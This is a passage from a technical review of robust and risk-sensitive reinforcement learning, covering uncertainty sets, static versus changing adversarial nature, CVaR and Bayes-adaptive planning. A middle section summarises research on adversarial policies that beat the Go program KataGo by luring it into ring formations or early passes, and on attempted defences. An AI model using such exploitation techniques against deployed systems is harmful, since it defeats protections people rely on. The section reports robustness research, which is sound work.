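The errors leave out flights that crashed. Kim and Sreenath report counting crashes over 20 flights. Zero crashes in 20 flights is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent. They also give crash rates of 12 and 16 per cent for two other methods, which are impossible with 20 flights, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

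An adversary can also make a robot too timid by choosing outcomes that could never happen. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this for robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. For example, a robot that slides a fried egg on to a plate can't see how much oil is on the spatula. The paper's adversary picks the worst next state from those that pass a plausibility test calibrated on data. On a real robot arm, using the resulting predictions as a safety filter cut failures from 44 to 13 per cent. Using them to choose among candidate actions raised the robot's success rate from 35 to 70 per cent.

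### The attacks on KataGo

Most of these experiments use an adversary as a stand-in for physics. Research on the board game Go shows what can happen when an opponent is actually trying to win. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which is a reason to expect such a program to be hard to exploit.

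In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's neural network about any position but couldn't see the network's weights, and it had to follow the ordinary rules of Go. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

One adversary, using only 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training, beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the rules used for computer Go. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

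Another adversary was trained against the patched version of KataGo, with 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

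The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's average strength therefore did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it. If the players take each colour equally often, an unexploitable policy would win at least half its games against anyone, so this result puts KataGo's exploitability at 47 percentage points or more.

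An opponent can learn the trick from game records, without practising against a frozen copy of the target. This matters because few real opponents may have access to such a copy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it this way and won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

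### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 using just 32 search steps. But after further training against the new versions, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined later versions of this defence and tried two defences of their own. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. They also built a new Go program on a transformer, because some people suspected that KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, caused its vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each program.

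| Program under attack | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
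| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table use some form of ring. The differences between the rings are subtle to humans, who find them all about equally easy to defend against.

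The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defence. But each finished program still had a weakness that a new attacker could find, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program.

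The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions where it is weak. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while others try to exploit it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. This measures resistance to an existing attack. KataGo's developers had also achieved such resistance, but a retrained adversary then overcame it.

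### Opponents who are not enemies

Zero-sum play can be wasteful when the other side isn't hostile. Suppose the traveller and the opponent are two couriers on the same pair of routes. If they choose the same route, they block each other and both earn 0. If they agree to swap routes every day, each averages 8. A courier who treats the other as an enemy, and so takes route 1 with probability 0.375, averages 3.75 whatever the other does.

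A defender of the zero-sum approach can reply that the 8, unlike the 3.75, depends on the other courier keeping the agreement. Also, while all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, the couriers' game has several with different payoffs. In one, the first courier always gets the better route, and in another the second does. A courier who knows the equilibria therefore still needs some idea of what the other expects before deciding what to do. The zero-sum policy makes most sense when the other side has a strong reason to do harm, or when a single betrayal would do serious damage.

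### How much a failed attack proves

Another objection is that any test with a trained adversary can overstate robustness. The worst case is the minimum return over all possible opponents, but training finds only one, so the return against that opponent is an upper bound on the true worst-case return. An uncertainty set that contains the true kernel gives a lower bound instead.

The version of KataGo that went through nine rounds shows how misleading an upper bound can be. The separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, and more training didn't help. The last attacker of the series won 42 per cent even when KataGo used 16 times as many steps, so a researcher who had tested only the separately trained attacker might have wrongly called the program robust at 4,096 steps.

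The usual reply is that a successful attack still proves a weakness exists, and that the effort needed to find one is worth measuring. Tseng and colleagues use the computing power an attacker needs as one measure of robustness. This measure is useful against opponents with limited budgets, but it can fall whenever someone invents a better attack.

For some games, researchers can calculate how much a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, in its two-player version, and calculated that a perfect opponent would gain less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for this calculation.

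## Whether the unknown part is fixed, redrawn or reactive

Researchers use the robust Bellman equation both for static uncertainty, where the unknown kernel stays fixed, and for dynamic uncertainty, where nature can choose a new one at every step. A Bayesian tries to learn a fixed kernel and considers it wasteful to plan without using the chance to learn. Much of the work on robust MDPs, by contrast, treats the two cases as interchangeable because of a theorem from 2005.

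### Why the two worst cases agree

The terms static and dynamic come from Garud Iyengar. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, working independently, called them time-stationary and time-varying. In the delivery drone example from *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while the wind changes during the flight. Some cases fall in between. A town setting up monitors around its no-fly zones may try several positions before settling on one, so the drone's chance of detection varies for a while and then stays constant.

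By Iyengar's theorem, the best guaranteed return is the same under static and dynamic uncertainty if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. In such a set, the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the rest. Grand-Clément proves the theorem in two steps.

The first step fixes a stationary policy π, which leaves nature facing an MDP of its own. The states of this MDP are the pairs (s, a), and the actions at each pair are the distributions that the set allows there. If nature picks the distribution p, the next pair is (s′, a′) with probability p(s′) times the probability that π chooses a′ in s′. Nature knows these probabilities, so it has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Such a policy uses the same distribution whenever the same pair comes up, so it is a fixed kernel. Nature therefore gains nothing from being able to change its choice when it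 faces a stationary policy.

The second step allows the agent to use memory. Write κ for a nature that may change its choice and P for a fixed kernel in the set. Then

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}\min_{P}R(\pi,P)\ \le\ \sup_{\pi}\inf_{\kappa}R(\pi,\kappa)\ \le\ \sup_{\pi}\min_{P}R(\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P).$$

The first inequality follows from the first step. The second holds because a nature that can change the kernel can also keep it fixed. The last holds because the agent on the right-hand side knows the kernel before it picks a policy, which cannot make it do worse. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the two ends are equal by a minimax theorem, so all the terms are equal.

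The equality with the right-hand end means that telling the agent the true kernel in advance wouldn't raise its guarantee, because the set contains a kernel so bad that even an agent who knew it could do no better than that guarantee. Learning about the kernel therefore can't raise the guarantee either, even when there is something to learn.

### A convenience that hides a difference

The theorem covers the best guarantee and the returns of stationary policies, but not policies that learn, for which the two kinds of nature can differ a great deal.

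Take the courier whose familiar route is on time with probability 0.52, and let her know only that the new route's probability X lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Deliveries continue for ever, each on-time delivery earns 1, and γ = 0.9. The robust policy is to stay on the familiar route, which is worth 0.52/(1 − 0.9) = 5.2 under either kind of nature. Another policy is to try the new route once, keep to it if the parcel arrives on time, and otherwise go back for good. With a fixed X, this is worth

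$$X(1+9X)+(1-X)\times 4.68,$$

where 9X is the discounted value of staying on the new route and 4.68 that of returning to the familiar one.

| Policy | X fixed at 0.3 | X fixed at 0.9 | Nature may change X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the familiar route | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Try the new route once | 4.39 | 8.66 | 3.80 |

If X is fixed, 0.3 is its worst value, so the experiment risks 0.81 of the guarantee for a possible gain of 3.46. A changing nature does more damage. It sets X to 0.9 for the first delivery, so that the courier probably adopts the route, and to 0.3 for every later one. A rival who wanted to mislead her might do this, but there is no reason to expect a road to behave this way. The robust value is 5.2 in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of nature the designer assumed or whether the experiment was worth considering.

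Two good arguments support using the single equation. First, as Suilen and colleagues note, the choice between static and dynamic uncertainty matters only if the process can return to the same state and action, so it makes no difference in many short tasks. Second, any error is on the safe side. A fixed kernel is one of a changing nature's options, so any return that a policy guarantees against the changing nature also holds for the fixed kernel. But a guarantee against a fixed kernel may not hold against a changing nature, as the courier's drop from 4.39 to 3.80 shows.

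The theorem also assumes that the agent can see its state. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* constructs an (s,a)-rectangular problem in which the agent sees its state only partly. The best value the agent can guarantee is 66⅔ if nature's choices are fixed and 65½ if nature can choose again. An agent that can't fully see its state generally needs memory, so its policy is no longer stationary, and nature can gain by basing later choices on what it saw earlier.

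### Models nobody believed in

The hidden switch example shows what the designer gives up to get a set the theorem covers. If the switch is stuck, the probability p that left is the good button is either 0 or 1, and an agent that learns from its first press guarantees 4.29.

Most of the theory assumes a convex set, which here means allowing every p between 0 and 1. The designer was unsure only about a stuck switch, which is one fixed fact, but the enlarged set also includes a model of pure chance. The kernel with p = 1/2 describes a switch that someone resets by tossing a fair coin before each press. With that kernel in the set, no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

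Making the set (s,a)-rectangular adds two kernels, one in which both buttons lead to the bad state and one in which both lead to the good state. The first reduces the guarantee to 0. The second has no effect, because the guarantee is a minimum over the set. Anyone who knows how the switch works can rule out both kernels.

| Set of kernels | A kernel that this set adds | Guarantee, fixed kernel | Guarantee, nature chooses before each press |
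|---|---|---|---|
| Two switch positions | | 4.29 | 2.37 |
| Every p from 0 to 1 | Coin toss before each press | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Separate probability for each button | Both buttons lead to the bad state | 0 | 0 |

Static and dynamic uncertainty give different results only in the first row. If nature chooses again before each press, it can already imitate any mixture by using one switch position on some visits and the other on the rest, so the larger second set adds nothing to what it can do. If the kernel is fixed, the larger set makes the worst case worse by 1.92.

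The damage goes beyond the number. Consider the policy of pressing a random button once and then keeping whichever button that press showed to be good. If p is fixed somewhere between 0 and 1, the first press succeeds half the time and each later one with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the policy earns

$$0.45+3.84\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right].$$

This is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2.37, so the learning policy has the same worst case as tossing a coin on every visit. But the learning policy earns 3.60 if p is 0.9 and 4.29 if the switch is stuck, while coin-tossing earns 2.37 whatever p is. The robust Bellman equation yields the coin-tossing policy because it considers only policies that depend on the current state alone. If nature resets the switch before each press, coin-tossing has the better worst case, because the learning policy then guarantees only 0.45.

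An engineer can recover some of the loss by shrinking the set as data arrive and replanning, as Suilen, Simão and colleagues do in their anytime method. Each new plan uses past data but still doesn't account for the benefit of what the agent will learn later.

### What nature knows when it chooses

If nature may change the kernel, it also matters what nature has observed by the time it chooses. Grand-Clément considers three cases. In each, the designer starts from a set 𝒫 that may link probabilities across states or actions.

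| When nature chooses | Set that determines the guarantee | Policy the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the state and the action | Smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing 𝒫 | Stationary, without randomising |
| After seeing the state, before the action | Smallest s-rectangular set containing 𝒫 | Stationary, possibly randomised |
| Before seeing the state | 𝒫 itself, with a new choice at each step | Possibly one that depends on time or history |

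A nature that moves last picks probabilities only for the current state and action. These don't have to agree with its choices elsewhere, so any link the designer wrote into 𝒫 has no effect. In the switch example, nature can set the switch after seeing which button was pressed, so it can always force the bad state using only the two allowed positions. A fixed kernel could guarantee the bad state only if both buttons led there. The guarantee of 0 is therefore far too pessimistic for a stuck switch but correct for an opponent who moves second.

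If nature moves after seeing the state but before the action, it must respect links between actions in that state but can ignore links between states. Whether nature sees the action first can make a large difference to what the agent gets. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 governs two actions. If nature sees the action first, it picks 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, and the agent gets 55. If nature must choose before the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent gets 75.

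In these two cases the agent never needs memory, even when 𝒫 itself is not rectangular. Nature's earlier choices don't constrain its later ones, so the past gives the agent no useful information about what nature will do next.

If nature must choose before seeing the state, it has to pick a whole kernel from 𝒫, links included. It can still pick a different kernel at the next step, and this alone can greatly change the return. For example, a shuttle runs between two depots and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The agent has no decisions to make. One kernel sends the shuttle to depot A from either depot, another sends it to depot B, and nature may mix them. With γ = 0.9, the average return under the worst fixed mixture is 4.99. If nature instead alternates between the two kernels, it can keep the shuttle moving at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

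When nature has to commit before seeing the state, the agent may also need a policy that changes over time. Grand-Clément's example has a near state and a far state, and the agent starts in either with probability 1/2. It can win a reward of 1 only from the near state, by picking the right one of two actions. Nature chooses between two kernels:

- Under the first kernel, action 1 wins from the near state and action 2 loses. From the far state, everything loses.
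- Under the second kernel, action 2 wins from the near state and action 1 loses. From the far state, the agent moves to the near state and plays again.

The run ends with a win or a loss, and γ = 1/2. If the agent starts far away and gets a second chance, nature knows where it is by then. The agent can do no better than choose each action with probability 1/2, so that second chance is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Now let z be the probability of action 1 at the first step. Nature's choice at that step leaves the agent with z/2 under the first kernel and (1 − z)/2 + 1/8 under the second, where the 1/8 comes from the runs that start far away. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

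$$\frac z2=\frac{1-z}{2}+\frac18,\qquad z=\frac58,$$

which guarantees 5/16. A stationary policy has to use the same probability at both steps. Its best compromise is 3/5, and it guarantees only 3/10.

Here the agent gains from a changing policy for a different reason than with the stuck switch. It learns nothing about the kernel and only needs to know which step it is on. At the first step nature doesn't know where the agent is, and the second kernel has a disadvantage for nature because it gives a distant agent another turn. The agent can therefore put more probability on the action that wins under the first kernel. One step later nature knows the state and no longer faces that disadvantage, so only an even mixture is safe.

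### The price of a fixed kernel

If the real uncertainty is a dented blade or a stuck switch, the obvious remedy is to keep the kernel fixed, keep its links and let the agent learn. The trouble is the computation. Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard even when there are just two candidate kernels:

$$\sup_{\pi}\min\left\{R(\pi,P_1),\,R(\pi,P_2)\right\}.$$

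Surprisingly, planning is easier when nature has more freedom. If nature can choose new transition probabilities after seeing the state, the agent has no use for memory, which is what makes planning hard to compute. The resulting problem is small, but its answer is pessimistic. If the kernel is fixed, the agent needs a policy that may depend on everything it has seen.

Researchers in formal verification study fixed kernels as multi-environment MDPs. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different kernels. One of them is true throughout, and the agent doesn't know which. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether some policy is certain to reach a target in every environment is PSPACE-complete, while the same question for partially observable MDPs is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it at least as hard and probably harder.

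*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) largely rules out sets that keep some realistic links and still allow a Bellman equation. For the equation to give the true worst case of every stationary policy, whatever the rewards, starting state and discount factor, the set must meet a recurring condition. For any values attached to the transitions, it must contain a single kernel that is the worst choice in every state at once. The set for the drone that flies to a depot and back in a steady wind fails this condition, because no one wind is worst for both legs. Among closed convex sets, only rectangular ones satisfy it.

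The exceptions are less useful than they look. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a fixed blend of a few underlying factors, and nature chooses the factors independently. Researchers proposed such sets as a less cautious alternative, since one factor can affect many states together. A Bellman equation works for them if rewards don't depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, under this condition, any stationary policy has the same worst case over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing it, so the links between states make no difference to the result. They also prove that fixed and changing natures are equivalent for sets of this kind, so a designer who relies on the equation generally can't express the difference between the two.

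Linked sets can still be handled with approximations or with methods for particular kinds of set. For the depot drone, working out both wind directions gives the correct 0.63. The rectangular answer of 0.49 would instead be correct if the wind could turn while the drone was at the depot. So the designer has to find out whether it can before calling either number too cautious.

### Policies prepared in advance

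*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for kernels that are unknown but fixed. The method computes a small set of policies before deployment, each of which depends only on the current state. Once the system is running, a simple rule selects among them as evidence comes in. Most of the computation happens in advance, whereas Bayes-adaptive planning must account for every belief the agent might come to hold.

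They judge a portfolio by its regret. For each kernel in the set, they take the best return available to someone who knew that kernel and subtract the return of the best policy in the portfolio. The regret of the portfolio Π is the largest such gap:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\left[\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}R(\pi,P)\right].$$

Their example is an actuator with an unknown slip p between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a calibration c from 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 1 and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single policy uses c = 1/2 and has a worst-case regret of 1/4, which occurs when p is 0 or 1. A portfolio of the three calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the worst-case regret to 1/16, and a portfolio of five evenly spaced calibrations reduces it to 1/64.

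Regret also deals well with the kernels that lowered the worst-case return for the hidden switch. A portfolio of two policies, always left and always right, has zero regret over all three sets in the table. When p = 1/2, or when both buttons lead to the bad state, every policy does equally well, so none has any regret. These kernels lower the guaranteed return because they are bad for every policy, whereas regret counts only the return that a better choice of policy could have saved.

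An agent can have zero regret and still incur losses. Engelen and colleagues point out that regret is calculated as if the agent used the best policy in the portfolio from the start, so it leaves out the loss from searching for that policy. With the stuck switch this loss is only 0.45, because a single press is enough to identify the best policy. In a problem where policies take hundreds of noisy steps to tell apart, the loss could be far larger than the regret figure suggests.

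Checking that a given portfolio meets a regret limit is also computationally hard, as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables. This is true even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. One difficulty is that the gap between two policies may be largest strictly inside an interval. In an example with one unknown probability x, the gap is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is zero at both ends of the interval and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54, so testing only the extreme kernels would miss the maximum.

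So Engelen and colleagues also give a practical method. It divides the uncertainty set into cells, computes a candidate policy for each cell and evaluates each candidate in every cell. It then groups candidates with similar patterns of regret until the portfolio is small enough. During operation, a standard rule called UCB picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its return, and each policy's estimate tightens as the policy is used.

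All of this depends on the kernel staying fixed while the rule compares the policies. An opponent who can reset the switch before each press can exploit a selector that relies on past successes.

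## Whether one objective can serve all three

A designer often can't tell whether an unknown kernel is fixed, redrawn or reactive, so a single cautious objective that covered every case would be convenient. A good mathematical argument for one is that guarding against bad luck and guarding against a bad model often require the same calculation.

### Bad luck or a bad model

Take the gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.95 and loses 20 with probability 0.05. Its CVaR at the 10 per cent level is −4. Now suppose the agent cares only about the mean but doubts the model, and so lets nature multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 10. Nature raises the probability of the loss from 0.05 to 0.5, and the mean becomes

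$$0.5\times 12+0.5\times(-20)=-4.$$

This is no coincidence. For any random return X,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi X]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1.$$

Here ξ is the weight that nature gives each outcome, and the last condition keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, note that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case mean of this kind, each with its own limits on the weights. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies a few consistency conditions. CVaR is coherent, but the quantile is not.

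The entropic risk measure has a similar form. Nature may choose any distribution q, but it pays a price for departing from the model's distribution p:

$$\text{ERM}_\theta(X)=\min_{q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[X]+\frac1\theta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With θ = 0.1, nature does best by raising the chance of a loss to 56 per cent. This lowers the mean to −6.03 and incurs a penalty of 10.25. Their sum, 4.22, is the gamble's entropic score. In 2012 Takayuki Osogami extended the result to MDPs. An agent that maximises the entropic measure of its return behaves like one that maximises its mean return against a nature penalised in this way for changing the transitions.

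Yinlam Chow and colleagues studied CVaR on the whole return in 2015. In their version, nature reweights the transitions at each step, but the weights along any run may multiply to at most 1/α. The agent's state includes a number y that starts at α and keeps track of this budget. Without discounting, their equation is

$$v(s,y)=\max_a\ \min_{\xi}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\xi(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+v\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\right],$$

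where no weight may exceed 1/y and the weights must average 1.

In the earlier example with a starting payment of 0 or 30, the objective was the mean of the worst half of runs, so y starts at 0.5. Nature uses its whole budget to make the starting payment of 0 certain. After a payment of 0, y is 1 and nature can change nothing more, so the agent maximises the mean and gambles. After a payment of 30, y is 0, so the agent considers only the worst outcome and takes the sure 10. This policy is the best one for that problem.

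But the equation can give the wrong answer, as Jia Lin Hau and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose half of all runs end with a return of 11, and in the other half the agent chooses between the sure 10 and the gamble. The mean over the worst half of runs is 10 if the agent takes the sure 10 and 9.45 if it gambles, and choosing at random does no better than 10. The equation gives 10.2 because it lets the agent choose after nature has divided its budget between the two halves, whereas CVaR scores a policy fixed in advance. For any given policy, CVaR still equals the lowest mean that nature can reach by reweighting whole runs, so the flaw is in the step-by-step method of finding the best policy.

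### What the match leaves out

CVaR is a worst case over a set of models, but that set depends only on α and the nominal model, not on how much the agent knows. Suppose one agent has seen 1 loss in 20 gambles and another has seen 1,000 losses in 20,000. Both estimate the chance of a loss at 5 per cent, and for both, CVaR at the 10 per cent level covers any chance up to 50 per cent. A Hoeffding interval at 95 per cent confidence reaches 35 per cent for the first agent and only 6 per cent for the second. A set meant to cover ignorance should shrink as data accumulate, but the CVaR set stays the same size, which is appropriate only for chance.

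The set can also be too small. If a loss has a one in a million chance in the model, multiplying that chance by 10 gives one in 100,000, which offers little protection if the true chance is 1 per cent. An outcome with probability 0 in the model keeps probability 0 under any weight, so no choice of α protects against a loss that the designer left out.

α doesn't limit an opponent. An opponent who decides the result of the gamble can make the agent lose every time, giving a mean of −20 instead of −4. Over a whole run, α = 0.1 allows the probability of a bad transition to double three times, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but a fourth doubling would exceed the limit of 10. A rival driver has no such limit and can close the gap on every lap.

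With a single objective, lowering α towards zero would lift the limit on every outcome the model allows, but the agent would then compare options only by their worst outcomes and refuse the gamble no matter how rare the loss was.

### One budget for chance and ignorance

A more promising approach is to include ignorance in the model before applying the risk measure. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, applies CVaR to the whole return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. This return varies both because the agent doesn't know the kernel and because transitions are random. Their example is a taxi route through a city centre that is fastest on average but occasionally very slow, when heavy traffic coincides with red lights.

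Rigter and colleagues prove that nature then has a single budget for both sources. At the 10 per cent level, for example, it can make a bad kernel five times as likely and a bad transition within that kernel twice as likely. Their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, searches a tree of possible futures in which nature acts as an adversary with this budget. The method builds on Chow and colleagues' result, so the flaw in that equation also casts doubt on the claim that solving the game gives the best CVaR. The scores below come from simulated runs and don't depend on that claim.

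One test used a version of the earlier betting game, again with 10 coins and six bets. The agent doesn't know its probability of winning, and its prior counts are 10/11 for a win and 1/11 for a loss. Because these counts are so small, a single loss raises the predicted chance of losing the next bet from 9 to 55 per cent.

| Policy | Mean | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0 |
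| RA-BAMCP, 20% level | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0 |
| RA-BAMCP, 3% level | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| CVaR with the average kernel, 3% level | 15.72 | 10.45 | 0 |
| Never bet | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A policy that guards against every possible probability of winning would never bet. RA-BAMCP almost never bets at the 3 per cent level, and at the 20 per cent level its behaviour falls between that policy and the one that maximises the mean. At the 20 per cent level, its mean return is about a fifth lower than the mean-maximising policy's, but its average over the worst 20 per cent of runs (the CVaR) is 3 coins higher. Both CVaR estimates have a standard error of about 1, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

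Planning with the average kernel fails at the 3 per cent level because it underestimates the probability of long streaks, as it did with the machine. The average kernel gives six losses in a row a probability of one in 1.8 million, but under the agent's belief it is 1.9 per cent.

In the other test, a car chose a route along four types of road with unknown travel times. At the 20 per cent level, RA-BAMCP raised the mean of the worst 20 per cent of runs from 21.5 to 27.8, well beyond the sampling error, while the overall mean fell from 50.2 to 38.3. In both tests, the researchers drew the true kernel from the agent's own prior in each of 2,000 runs. The results support using one risk measure for chance and ignorance when the prior is right, but the researchers did not test a wrong prior.

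*One Risk to Rule Them All*, a 2023 conference paper, applies the idea to offline learning. Its algorithm, 1R2R, trains several neural networks on the recorded data. For each action, it samples possible next states from all the networks, gives more weight to those with low values, and trains the policy on the result. Where data are scarce, the networks' predictions differ, so the samples spread out and the reweighting penalises the action more.

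Rigter and colleagues work out the penalty for a simple case in which both the noise and the disagreement follow bell curves. If the noise has standard deviation σ_A, the disagreement has standard deviation σ_E, and value rises one for one with the next state, CVaR at the 10 per cent level subtracts about

$$1.75\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

from the mean. An action with noise of 3 and disagreement of 4 therefore gets the same penalty as one with noise of 4 and disagreement of 3.

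They tested the algorithm on converting currency at a random exchange rate and on choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. The table compares it with two simplified versions of itself, with RAMBO, the earlier worst-case method, and with CODAC, which uses separate techniques for chance and ignorance. Scores range from roughly 0 to 100.

| Method | Guards against | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, mean | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, mean |
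|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | Both | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with one network | Chance | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | Ignorance | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | Neither | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | Both | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

In the currency task, guarding only against chance gave nearly all of the benefit in the worst runs. RAMBO, which guards only against ignorance, did no better in those runs than the version with no protection. In the HIV task, RAMBO matched 1R2R. On robot benchmarks with no randomness, training without the reweighting failed on several datasets, so aversion to ignorance helped there.

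1R2R did badly on some noisy walking tasks. On one dataset that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, it averaged 10.8 over its worst 10 per cent of runs, compared with 60.2 for TD3+BC, a simpler method that ignores risk. The researchers also tuned 1R2R and many of its rivals by trying policies in the actual environment, which a user with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

"One Risk to Rule Them All" acknowledges that its algorithm, 1R2R, does not distinguish between sources of uncertainty, and suggests adjusting the aversion to each source separately. In offline training, the agent can't learn from trying an unfamiliar action, so it makes sense to treat that action like a risky one. The courier with a new route, however, can use what she learns on later deliveries. RA-BAMCP can take this into account because it updates its belief during the run, whereas 1R2R does not.

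### Between the average and the worst case

Other methods average over chance and apply caution only to uncertainty about which transition kernel is correct, partly to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case policies.

Percentile optimisation, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010, looks for the policy with the highest return z that the agent believes it will reach with probability at least 1 − ε:

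$$\max_{\pi,\,z}\ z\quad\text{with}\quad \Pr\left[R(\pi,P)\ge z\right]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

For the machine with an unknown chance of survival, the 10 per cent quantile is 1.10, compared with an average of 2.56 and a worst case of 1. Finding the policy that maximises this quantile is NP-hard in general, and the objective does not measure how bad the worst 10 per cent of kernels are.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) instead takes the mean over the worst fraction of kernels. This is much less cautious than CVaR over all outcomes. Suppose the gamble's chance of loss is equally likely to be 5 or 7 per cent. The mean over the worse half of the kernels is 9.76, while the mean over the worst half of all outcomes is only 8.16. An agent offered a sure 9 would gamble under the first measure but not under the second.

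In 2019 Marek Petrik and Reazul Hasan Russel used a belief to build smaller uncertainty sets. The usual set has to contain the true kernel with high confidence, but they observed that for a valid lower bound it only has to contain some kernel at least as bad as the true one for the values that matter. Suppose 100 tries of the action that leads to states worth 10, 4 or 0 reached them 70, 20 and 10 times. Hoeffding intervals gave a worst case of 6.25. With starting counts of 1, the agent can be 95 per cent sure that the expected value is above about 7.1, so a set containing one distribution with that value would be enough for this step. Part of the gain comes from the prior, and part from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality. The next states' values also depend on the sets chosen elsewhere, so Petrik and Russel's algorithm has to adjust the sets and the values together.

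Bayesian-risk MDPs, which Lin, Ren and Zhou introduced in 2022, apply a risk measure to the belief at every step. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use a quantile:

$$v(s)=\max_a\left\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_\alpha\Big(\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big)\right\},$$

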